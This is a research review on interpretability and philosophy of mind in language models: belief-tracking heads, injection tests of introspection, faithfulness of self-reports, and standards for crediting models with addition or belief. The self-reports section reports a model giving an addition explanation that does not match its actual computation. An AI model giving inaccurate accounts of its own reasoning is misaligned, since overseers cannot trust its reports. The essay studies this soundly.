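The belief heads are harder to connect with the other two accounts. Wang and colleagues removed each head throughout the prompt, so they cannot tell whether it acts when the model reads about James's belief or when it reaches the question. A head could be part of a router only if it acts at the question. The heads also do not seem to be enough for following what characters see. Wang and colleagues report a belief head in Pythia-2.8B, but when Steele and colleagues gave that model the story about Carol and the two painters, without worked examples, it tended to name whichever color came last.

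## Whether the belief mechanism is specific to minds

The mechanism a language model uses to answer questions about what a character believes may also be used for questions unrelated to minds. Even careful tracing of the mechanism through stories about belief cannot show whether it is. Testing it on a matched task that doesn't involve minds, such as the false-photograph task, can help, although psychologists still disagree about what that task shows in people.

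### The false-photograph control

In the false-photograph task, the child has to say where the marble is in a picture taken before Anne moved it. As in the Sally-Anne story, the right answer is the old location. A child who fails both tasks may have trouble with outdated information in general, while one who fails only the belief task seems to have a problem with beliefs in particular.

Typically developing children find the two tasks about equally hard. Autistic children usually pass the photograph task and fail the belief task. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports the same pattern in deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign. Many psychologists took the autistic children's results as evidence that people have a mechanism devoted to beliefs, but the deaf children's results suggest that missing early language can produce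 the same gap. Brain imaging also seems to support a dedicated mechanism. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, as in earlier studies, false-belief stories activated several regions more strongly than photograph stories did, including the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

The comparison is flawed because the photograph correctly shows where the marble was, whereas Sally is wrong about where it is now. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, reviews studies that use a signpost instead. The sign points to an ice cream van at the playground, the van moves to the church, and the child has to say where the sign shows the van to be. In typically developing children, scores on this task correlate strongly with scores on the belief task. Autistic children do poorly on both, and Leekam concludes that their difficulty extends to representations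 in general.

Photograph stories may also be harder to follow. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, gave 15 adults both kinds of story, and they answered more slowly after the photograph stories. They made the most mistakes on questions about what the photograph showed, and those were the only questions that people with better working memory answered more accurately (a correlation of 0.53). Activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls as working memory load rises, so the imaging results may partly reflect how hard the control stories are.

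Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, designed a task that avoids several of these problems. Participants watched videos of two identical boxes without seeing which one held an object. In the belief version, a woman looks into the boxes and leaves, a man swaps them, and she returns and marks the box she thinks holds the object. In the other version, the clue is a photograph taken before the swap, which is now misleading about the present, just as the woman's belief is. Four of the 11 patients passed both tasks and seven failed both. Three of the seven who failed did well on trials that tested only memory and the ability to ignore a tempting answer. The result fits either a general process or a specialized mechanism that handles photographs as well as beliefs, and the researchers could not rule out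 two separate deficits.

The best evidence for a mechanism specific to minds comes from healthy adults. Cohen, Sasaki and German (2015), in *Specialized mechanisms for theory of mind*, found that people judge statements about false beliefs faster and more accurately than statements about false written notes, which can also be wrong about the present. Two further experiments gave evidence against task demands as the explanation. But people reason about beliefs every day and about misleading notes only occasionally, so practice could produce the same advantage.

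### One signal for beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues made this kind of comparison inside a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one of their belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob drives it to Juniper Lane while she watches or after she has left. The task is to name the place where Alice would go to find the truck. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before or after the move.

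The third version is a few lines of Python. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, whereas `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`. The program changes one element of `a` and then looks up the same element of `b`. A copy therefore corresponds to a false belief, and a second name to a true one.

The researchers say that a belief, photograph or list has "diverged" if it keeps an old value after the world has changed. To find the heads that carry this information, they patched each of the model's 1,920 attention heads separately, at the final token of the prompt. They scored each patch by how far it moved the model toward a predicted answer:

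`margin = logit of the predicted answer − logit of the original right answer`

`score = margin after patching − margin before patching`

Three comparisons separate divergence from the answer itself:

- *Only divergence changes.* In the first story, the truck moves from Elm to Juniper unseen, so Alice would go to Elm. In the second, it moves from Juniper to Elm while she watches, so she would again go to Elm. If a head signals that a belief is outdated, copying its output from the first story to the second should push the model toward Juniper, which is wrong for both.
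- *Only the answer changes.* Alice's belief is outdated in both stories, or up to date in both, but the streets are exchanged.
- *Both change.* The streets stay the same, but Alice misses the move in one story and sees it in the other.

The heads that mattered most for divergence were in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that mattered most for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.21. Their sum correlated at 0.98 with the scores for the third comparison, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. This suggests that the earlier heads signal whether to use the old or the current value, and the later heads retrieve that value.

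The same heads tended to matter in all three tasks, as the correlations between their scores show:

| Tasks compared | When divergence changes | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

For divergence, the belief stories resemble the Python programs more than they resemble the photograph stories, although both kinds of story involve the same trucks and streets. This counts against the idea that the model has memorized the plot of the Sally-Anne story. The later heads are even less specialized. Their scores on belief stories correlated at 0.91 with their scores on stories where the only question is where something is.

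The same heads can send different signals in different tasks, so the researchers also tested whether the signal was shared. They chose 22 heads that mattered for divergence in the belief stories. For each task, they computed the average difference in these heads' output between outdated and up-to-date prompts, then added it as a direction to the heads' output on other prompts. On belief stories, the direction from photographs moved the model toward the other answer by 23.2 logits more than a random direction did, compared with 20.9 for the direction from beliefs and 15.6 for the one from code. If these heads also carried a signal needed only for beliefs, the direction from photographs should have had a smaller effect than the one from beliefs.

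The signal transferred less well to the other tasks. On photograph stories, the belief direction had 68 percent of the effect of the photographs' own direction, and the code direction had 23 percent. On code, the belief direction had 36 percent of the effect of code's own direction, and the photograph direction had 39 percent. The heads therefore seem to carry a shared signal and some task-specific information. However, the comparison favors each task's own direction, because the researchers computed and tested it on the same prompts.

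In Gemma-2-27B, the divergence heads again came before the answer heads and overlapped for beliefs and photographs. The researchers ran the steering experiments only in Qwen.

### What the shared signal leaves open

In all the stories, the text mentions the outdated location first, so a head that signals "use the first location" would look the same as one that signals divergence. The Python programs can separate the two. Across 144 programs, the divergence heads' outputs correlated strongly with whether the list was a copy (0.85) and only weakly with the position of the requested element (at most 0.21). In a second set of programs, position was the better predictor, so the researchers also patched heads between prompts whose answers were at the same position. The effects were still about 90 percent or more of their usual size.

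The second set of programs also leaves the signal's meaning unclear. A copied list can differ from the changed original in only one element. The heads' outputs reflected whether the list was a copy but showed no significant sign of reflecting whether the requested element had changed. In a story, the equivalent would be a signal that Alice missed something, whether or not she is wrong about what the question asks. The original list changed in every program, so the signal might even mean that the copy is a separate record rather than that it is out of date.

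The objection to the photograph task applies here too, because neither an old photograph nor a copied list is mistaken about anything. The experiments show that the model uses the same signal for false beliefs and for records that are merely old, but not that it represents a belief as wrong. A version with a misleading signpost would be a closer match to a false belief.

Removing the signal also changed few answers in a separate experiment, in which Sahin and colleagues altered the model's activity just before the later heads. Adding the signal to true-belief stories reduced accuracy from 93 to 64 percent, while three control directions left it between 78 and 98 percent. Subtracting it from false-belief stories reduced accuracy only from 97 to 94 percent, about as much as the control directions did, although the right answer's lead shrank by an average of 13.5 logits. Something else may therefore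 help keep the model answering with the old location, and the experiment does not show whether it is specific to beliefs.

The largest gap is how the model arrives at the signal. In another story, Alice dyes her hair violet and either avoids her friend Jennifer or phones to tell her. The call changes what Jennifer believes about Alice's hair, but not the photo on an ID card. The model has to distinguish these cases, and it may do so while reading the story. The researchers patched only the final token, by which point the model may already have worked out whether Jennifer knows. Three different procedures, one for each task, could lead to the same signal. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that belief-specific circuits may exist elsewhere in the model, and that the regular structure of their prompts could let the model use strategies that would fail in more varied stories.

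### Beliefs and indirect language

A mechanism could also represent more than beliefs and still be specific to minds. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). For example, a driver stuck in traffic who says they will be early is probably being ironic. Models that reuse representations of mental states for both tasks may have what the researchers call a social world model.

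Across 48 open-weight models, average scores on theory of mind and pragmatics correlated at 0.68. Larger models did better on both, but even after controlling for size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. Any reasoning ability that both kinds of task require could explain this.

To look for shared mechanisms, the researchers borrowed a method from brain imaging. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 short items, only some of which require reasoning about minds. The controls for the false-belief stories include items about outdated photographs and bus schedules. In 20 models, the researchers compared each unit's activity on the two kinds of item, where a unit is one number in the vector that a layer outputs. They then set the units with the clearest difference, at most 1 percent of the total, to zero. As a control, they did the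 same to an equal number of units with the least difference. They repeated this with eight ways of selecting units.

The table gives the average effects on the scale of the statistical model, where a higher number means more harm. According to the model, the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying in the interval.

| Effect of the ablation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
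| Harm to theory of mind beyond the control ablation | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Harm to pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Harm to pragmatics beyond the control ablation | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Harm to general language | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Harm to pragmatics beyond harm to general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence for shared machinery suggestive because the first four intervals exclude zero. But the control ablation did about three quarters as much harm as the main one, and the last interval includes zero, so the main ablation may have harmed language in general as much as it harmed pragmatics.

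The averages also depend heavily on one of the eight selections, which used stories about economic games. For that selection, the harm to theory of mind beyond the control was 0.49, while the other seven estimates average almost zero. The same ablation also clearly harmed general language (0.36, interval 0.06 to 0.64).

In 13 of the models, the researchers also tested entity tracking, in which a model reads what several boxes contain and must say what is in one of them. The ablated units had been chosen because they respond differently to stories about minds, but for most selections, ablating them harmed entity tracking, which involves no minds, more than any other task. Analogy problems suffered less, so the damage was not uniform. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may rely partly on entity tracking, which fits the divergence study better than it fits a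 purely social mechanism.

Both studies can still be right about what they found. Comparing belief stories with photograph stories tends to hide what the two have in common, so the method from brain imaging could easily miss the divergence heads. The units it does find may be specific to minds, or they may respond to differences in wording between the two kinds of story.

### What a general mechanism implies about the test

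False-belief stories may fail to measure theory of mind in language models. If a model answers them with heads that also look up values in Python lists, it could answer correctly by using the divergence signal to track old and current values, without understanding beliefs. This argument is most convincing for simple stories, where a belief, like a photograph, only records how things were. But beliefs also change when people hear news, combine with desires to produce actions, and can be about other people's beliefs. A model that handled all of this would need more than a signal for outdated records.

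The other conclusion is that theory of mind consists partly of general mechanisms. Stone and Gerrans defend this view for people in *What's domain-specific about theory of mind?* (2006). They propose that simple social mechanisms, such as following someone's gaze, work with a general ability to think about representations, and they doubt that people need a separate mechanism for beliefs. They attribute patients' equal difficulty with beliefs and other representations to damage to this general ability. If they are right, requiring a model to have heads that serve only beliefs would set a standard that people may not meet.

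This defense needs both parts, however. Stone and Gerrans hold that a general ability to handle representations contributes to theory of mind because other mechanisms supply it with information about what people see and attend to. The divergence study found a candidate for the general ability in Qwen but did not look for the other mechanisms. Researchers could look for them by patching the sentence about the phone call to Jennifer. If the model links being told something with knowing it, the patch should change the later signal when the question is about Jennifer's belief but not when it is about the ID photo. If the signal changes in both cases, the model may be using the newest hair color whenever someone mentions it.

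## Self-reports and the processes they describe

A sum is right or wrong however the model worked it out, but judging a report about one's own thinking also requires knowing where it came from. Someone who says they chose a hotel because it was quiet may be drawing on how they made the choice, or may be guessing from what people usually want in a hotel. The explanation can be true in either case, but only the first is introspection. Because introspection is defined partly by its mechanism, evidence from inside a model matters more here than it does for addition or false-belief stories.

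### A correct answer with a schoolbook explanation

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced its answer to the sum in this conversation and found the same two paths as when it was given the sum alone, one for rough size and one for the last digit. The explanation is partly right, since the last-digit path combines the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no step that carries a 1.

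They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned addition itself in a different way, so its explanation need not match how it adds. If the model had carried the 1, its explanation would have been accurate but might still have come from textbooks.

Such shortcuts can be hard to notice. In one type of experiment, a model has to predict labels that researchers computed from its internal activity, which seems to require access to that activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers given only the input words predicted such labels about as well as the models did. With labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

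### The injection test

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must also affect the report through processes inside the network, not only through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent something about the state itself before or while it reports it.

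The last condition excludes a case that meets the other three. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model toward the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" only because that is now the most likely next word.

To test for introspection, Lindsey changed a model's internal state and asked about the change:

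1. Record the model's activity as it is about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. On the other trials, add nothing.
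4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A tendency to say "bread" does not by itself make a model more likely to answer "yes", so Lindsey treats a correct "yes" as indirect evidence for the fourth condition. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. Anthropic's public models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors also did not make the models answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is "no".

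### Noticing a change without knowing its content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports higher detection rates but poor identification in two large open-weight models. The researchers injected 821 concepts and counted only coherent answers. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 percent, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 percent of trials at any layer. About three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", regardless of the injected concept.

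Some of the detections may reflect a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen also reported in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so this tendency does not explain the whole effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general shift toward "yes" accounted for all apparent detection in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the same model could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88 percent accuracy, which a shift toward "yes" cannot explain.

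Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model choosing only between an injection and an ordinary trial can succeed by noticing that something is odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Both still failed to distinguish these trials from injections when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options.

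How damaging this is depends on what the model claims. A prompt about an obsession also puts the model in an unusual state, so "something unusual is going on in me" would be true on both kinds of trial, while "someone altered my activity" would be true on only one. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) accepts the weaker claim as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states. They point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is unusually long would detect injections reliably without monitoring anything. Such a rule and a model that represents its own states could give identical answers, so telling them apart requires evidence about the mechanism.

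### The circuits behind a detection report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced such a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, which detected about 39 percent of injections. Late in the network, features they call gates promote the answer "no" by default. Many earlier features each respond to a disturbance in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell to 10 percent. The same change reduced the model's accuracy at naming the concept in a forced guess only from 58 to 46 percent. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms, as the guesses of "apple" suggested.

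The gates were much weaker before the model's final stages of training. Before chat training, Gemma produced reports of detecting a thought in 42 percent of trials without one, and about equally often in trials with one.

Zou and colleagues gave three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters a harder task: naming which of ten tokens had received an injection, or answering "none". Average accuracy on injected trials was 44 to 66 percent, although the researchers had selected concepts that each model located well. They found one group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports a position and another, of only one or two heads, that affects which position it reports. They then combined the first group's activity from an injection at one token with the second group's activity from an injection at another. The models named the second group's token in 38 to 40 percent of trials and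 the first group's in 3 to 5 percent.

These circuits are evidence against the simplest alternative explanations. Random vectors of the same length did not help the models locate an injection, so a rule based on length cannot explain their success. A general bias toward answering "yes" cannot explain how they chose among ten positions. But a circuit that combines many small signs of disturbance could still be detecting only that something is abnormal, and neither study shows that the model represents the disturbance as a fact about itself.

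A model's activity can also contain information about an injection even when its answers don't reflect that information. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activity of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them about it. A real change received a higher detection rating than a sham one with probability 0.5007, where 0.5 means guessing. Yet linear probes distinguished altered from unaltered activity with 75 and 96 percent accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change. These results may differ from those of Zou and colleagues because the tasks differed and because Zou and colleagues chose favorable concepts, layers and strengths.

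Self-reports also depend on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reported 0.3 percent of injections by default but 39.9 percent after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms hardly increased. A failed self-report is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information, just as a wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

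### Decisions and reports that use the same parts

Injections are artificial, and users usually want to know whether a model can explain its own decisions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) propose a test for this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. If a report is grounded in a decision process, the model should use some of the same internal parts to decide and to report.

They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character has five hidden weights between −100 and 100, for example for the noise level and room size of a hotel. The value of an option is

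`value = sum of (weight × attribute, scaled from 0 to 1)`

Suppose a character weights noise at −100 and room size at 40. A hotel with noise 0.2 and size 0.5 has the value −20 + 20 = 0, and one with noise 0.6 and size 1 has the value −60 + 40 = −20, so the model should choose the first. During training the model sees only such choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask how heavily it weighted each attribute. They then compute

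`decision performance = correlation of weights inferred from choices with the hidden weights`

`faithfulness = correlation of weights inferred from choices with the reported weights`

The hidden weights are random because a model might otherwise be able to describe them accurately using common sense alone. Before any training, all but the smallest model described their choices better than chance, and the researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports.

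The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well before it could describe its choices:

| Training steps | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained it to give reports. To compare the two stages, the researchers froze both versions and added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to each, which they trained on one new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported faithfully. For every part of an adapter, they estimated how much it contributed to decisions and how much to reports. This gives two lists of scores, *d* and *r*, which they compared with

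`similarity = (d · r) / (|d| × |r|)`

If a model's decisions depended on three of its parts with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and its reports depended on the same parts with scores of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, the similarity would be 0.36. The measured similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.36.

A direct intervention supported these estimates. The researchers ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share.

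Reports may be unfaithful when the decision is computed too late in the network for the process that produces reports to use it. In both the faithful and unfaithful models, reports depended most on layer 38 of 64. Decisions also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of 40 layers made reports markedly more faithful than training all of them.

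The main weakness is that all the faithful models share one starting version and all the unfaithful models share the other, so the difference in similarity may reflect longer training in general. Within the early version, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only 0.20 across 100 characters, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method cannot reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues add that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from another source.

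### Sharing without self-knowledge

High similarity can also mislead. Suppose the model has stored the fact that Prometheus, one of the characters, hates noise. It uses this fact both when it picks a hotel for him and when someone asks how heavily it weighted noise. The decision and the report share a component, and the report is accurate. But the model may only be describing Prometheus, as a travel agent could describe a client without remembering how they booked the room. The separate conversations make this reading more plausible, because the earlier decision is not in the model's context when it reports.

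*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a 2025 post by Morris and Plunkett, describes how training could change a model's behavior and its self-description separately, so that the two match although neither depends on the other. Finding a component that both use makes two separate copies of the preference less likely, but it does not show that the report is about the decision.

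The shared component may also be less specific than a stored preference. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a single vector to a model's activations can reproduce the self-descriptions that models give after training on insecure code. If the same vector also led a model to write such code, the overlap between self-report and behavior would be large, but the vector might only make insecure code more prominent in whatever the model writes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) similarly found that different directions change a model's reports about risk and its risky choices, and that any computation they share may reflect the topic of risk or the process of producing an answer.

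### What to test inside the model and what to test in its answers

Researchers need internal evidence to establish whether a model's self-report is grounded in the process it describes. Two models can make the same choices and give the same reports even when only one bases its reports on the preference that guides its choices, and researchers have to intervene on the models' internals to tell them apart. They also need internal evidence to determine whether a model's report that it has detected something involves a representation of the model's own state.

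Judging whether a self-report is accurate still requires behavioral evidence. Atkinson and colleagues could call a report faithful only because they had inferred the weights from the model's choices, and without that comparison a similarity of 0.34 would have no clear meaning. Behavioral trials are also the only way to measure false alarms or to tell whether a model mistakes an odd prompt for an injected thought.

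Testing whether a model's self-report describes its decision process requires both mechanistic and behavioral evidence. In the case of Prometheus, researchers could leave the stored preference about noise intact but block its influence on the model's choices, then check that noise no longer affects new choices. With the block still in place, they would ask the model how heavily it weights noise. If it still reports a strong dislike, it is describing Prometheus rather than how it now chooses. If the reported weight falls to match the new choices, and the model still answers correctly that Prometheus hates noise, the report follows the decision process.

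## What kind of mechanism would count as having the capacity

An experiment can show which process produces a model's answers, but people may still disagree about whether that process counts as adding, believing or introspecting. Philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding this. Addition is a good case for comparing these standards because researchers have described three different ways of doing it. A lookup table stores each answer separately, a bag of heuristics combines many small rules, and a rotation algorithm turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

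### Block's lookup machine

On one view, only behavior matters. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with knowing a language as readily as we would a person, however different its internal mechanisms were. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against a strong version of this view, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block's counterexample is his lookup machine, which has this capacity but no intelligence.

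Block imagines a machine whose programmers have written one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then one to everything a person might say next, and so on for an hour of conversation. The machine only finds its place in this tree and prints the next entry. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every joke and argument it produces. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

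Such a machine would be impossibly large. By Block's rough estimate, it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that a claim about what intelligence is fails if a counterexample is merely conceivable. For addition, the example is realistic. A table for all pairs of numbers with up to *n* digits has

`10^n × 10^n = 10^(2n) entries`

A table of answers for every pair of numbers with up to two digits has only 10,000 entries. Each additional digit makes the table 100 times larger, whereas the schoolbook method needs only one more column.

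The table's explosive growth may not fully explain why it is disqualified. Block considers amending the definition of intelligence to exclude such growth, and points out that anyone who accepts this has already conceded his main claim, since the amendment refers to internal processing. He also doubts that the amendment is enough. A computer that imitated you by calculating the path of every particle in your body might avoid the explosive growth, and he would not call it intelligent either.

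On Block's argument, a machine could be intelligent without working as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but who turn out to process information very differently. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He rules out one kind of process but doesn't say which others qualify. His machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he suspects has to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he cannot define it.

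A bag of heuristics falls into this gap. Block does mention a machine that saves memory by combining a smaller tree with a "bag of tricks", like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chat program, which could answer a remark about the user's father with a stock question about fathers. He thinks such tricks don't make the machine smarter. The rules in Llama 3 8B do more than these tricks, because a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" takes both numbers into account, while the stock question ignores most of what the person said.

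### Generality instead of resemblance

Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general and flexible a system's computations are. A giant table of memorized sums fails this standard because it is useless on new problems, while a general algorithm passes even if no person has ever used it. They call it mechanistic chauvinism to take any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people or better.

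Millière and Rathkopf treat human abilities as a good place to start looking, but not as a requirement. This is their reply to the possible objection that the human way of doing things is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text people wrote. If the definition of a capacity included its physical implementation in a brain, no silicon computer could have it, whatever experiments found.

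This reply works against a requirement that the system be physically like a human. It works less well against a requirement that the system follow the same steps as a human, because a silicon computer could meet it, for example by carrying a one when it adds. Requiring the human algorithm makes sense when a model is presented as a theory of human thought, as Centaur was, because a different algorithm would then be evidence against the theory. The requirement is harder to justify when the claim is only that a model can add, especially since people do not all add in the same way.

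### Three tiers of understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* replaces the single question of whether a model understands with three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* means that a model connects different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
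- *State-of-the-world understanding* means that a model links such features into facts, for example that Marie Curie was a physicist, and in some cases updates them, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- *Principled understanding* means that a model has a compact circuit that generates the facts, so it no longer needs to memorize them. The main example is the small network that learned modular addition by rotation.

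On this scale, a rotation algorithm clearly ranks above a lookup table. Heuristics are harder to place. The paper cites the same studies of addition in language models twice, once to show that large models contain circuits like the small network's, and once as an example of many separate heuristics that together produce an answer.

The paper's explanation is that a model runs a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality in parallel. It cites an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that matter only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text word for word and at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. One model can therefore contain both memorized answers and general methods, so it may be more useful to ask which of them produces the answer to a given problem than whether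 the whole model understands addition.

### Conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. All four are matters of degree:

- *Accuracy:* on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the state is mostly right.
- *Coherence:* a model that believes Paris is in France also disbelieves that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence does not change the belief.
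- *Uniformity:* the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- *Use:* the model relies on the state when it decides what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single criterion is enough on its own. Accuracy is not enough because a truth probe can fail on negated sentences. When they added such sentences to one test, accuracy fell from more than 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Coherence is not enough because a model could represent what most Westerners believe as coherently as it represents its own beliefs.

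The conditions concern beliefs, but we can apply them to a model's beliefs about sums. A lookup table with correct entries meets these conditions well, because the entries agree with one another and the model uses them to answer. This result is reasonable, since someone who has memorized that 7 + 5 is 12 does believe it. But a mechanism can be enough for believing that a sum is correct without being enough for working it out.

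Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss a model that tracks truth using different methods for different subjects. They say it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Similarly, one could say that a model with many small rules can add, in some sense, although no single part of it does the adding.

Such rules may still involve representations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, contrasts representation with memorization and table lookup. Like Millière and Buckner, he looks for a state that carries information and influences behavior, and he adds that using the information should make the behavior robust to small changes in conditions. A neuron that tracks the approximate size of a result could meet all three criteria without being part of a general algorithm.

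The table below applies the standards to each mechanism in its pure form:

| Standard | Lookup table | Bag of heuristics | Rotation algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than stored answers | No: every answer is a copy | Not ruled out: the rules produce answers that nobody stored | Not ruled out, for the same reason |
| Generality and flexibility | No: it has nothing to offer on a new pair | Partly: it handles new pairs, but nothing guarantees the right total | Yes, for numbers that its circles can tell apart |
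| Principled understanding | No: it holds only separate facts | Unclear: each rule covers many sums, but no principle unites the rules | Yes: one principle generates all the sums |
| Beliefs about sums | Yes, for sums in the table | To a degree: errors make the answers inconsistent | Yes: it encodes every sum in the same way |
| The human algorithm | No, although people recall small sums | No: it has no carrying step | No: people do not add angles |

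The standards differ most on heuristics, the mechanism with perhaps the best direct evidence in language models. They also use different terms. Block is concerned with intelligence, but a person can agree that a calculator adds without thinking it is intelligent.

### How people do mental arithmetic

Most adults know 7 + 5 by heart but have to work out 226 − 68. Some borrow, as taught at school, while others subtract 70 and add 2. Even the schoolbook method for addition relies on memory, because it breaks every problem into single-digit sums, of which there are only 100. People can also estimate the size of an answer and check its last digit separately, which resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

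People who are good at mental arithmetic often calculate without a single general procedure, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot add. To conclude that a model lacks the capacity to add because it uses heuristics, we would also have to assume that this capacity requires a single general procedure.

But people usually have a procedure to fall back on. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* says that people depend heavily on shortcuts and competing processes, but can override a shortcut and look for a principle that covers more cases. Someone who cannot add two 20-digit numbers mentally can do it on paper, one column at a time. If a model's accuracy collapses on longer numbers, it may have the shortcuts without the procedure, in which case the comparison with people no longer supports the claim that it can add.

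The same test applies to the rotation algorithm, since an elegant method may have a narrow range too.

### Kripke's problem and longer numbers

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, connect such failures with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic replies that by "plus" you may have meant "quus" all along:

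`x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, otherwise 5`

Every sum you have done fits both rules, so your past answers cannot show that 125, rather than 5, is the correct next answer. Barman and colleagues argue that the same problem applies to a model's training text and to any benchmark, since both are finite. A model with a high score could be computing any of many functions that agree with addition only on the numbers tested.

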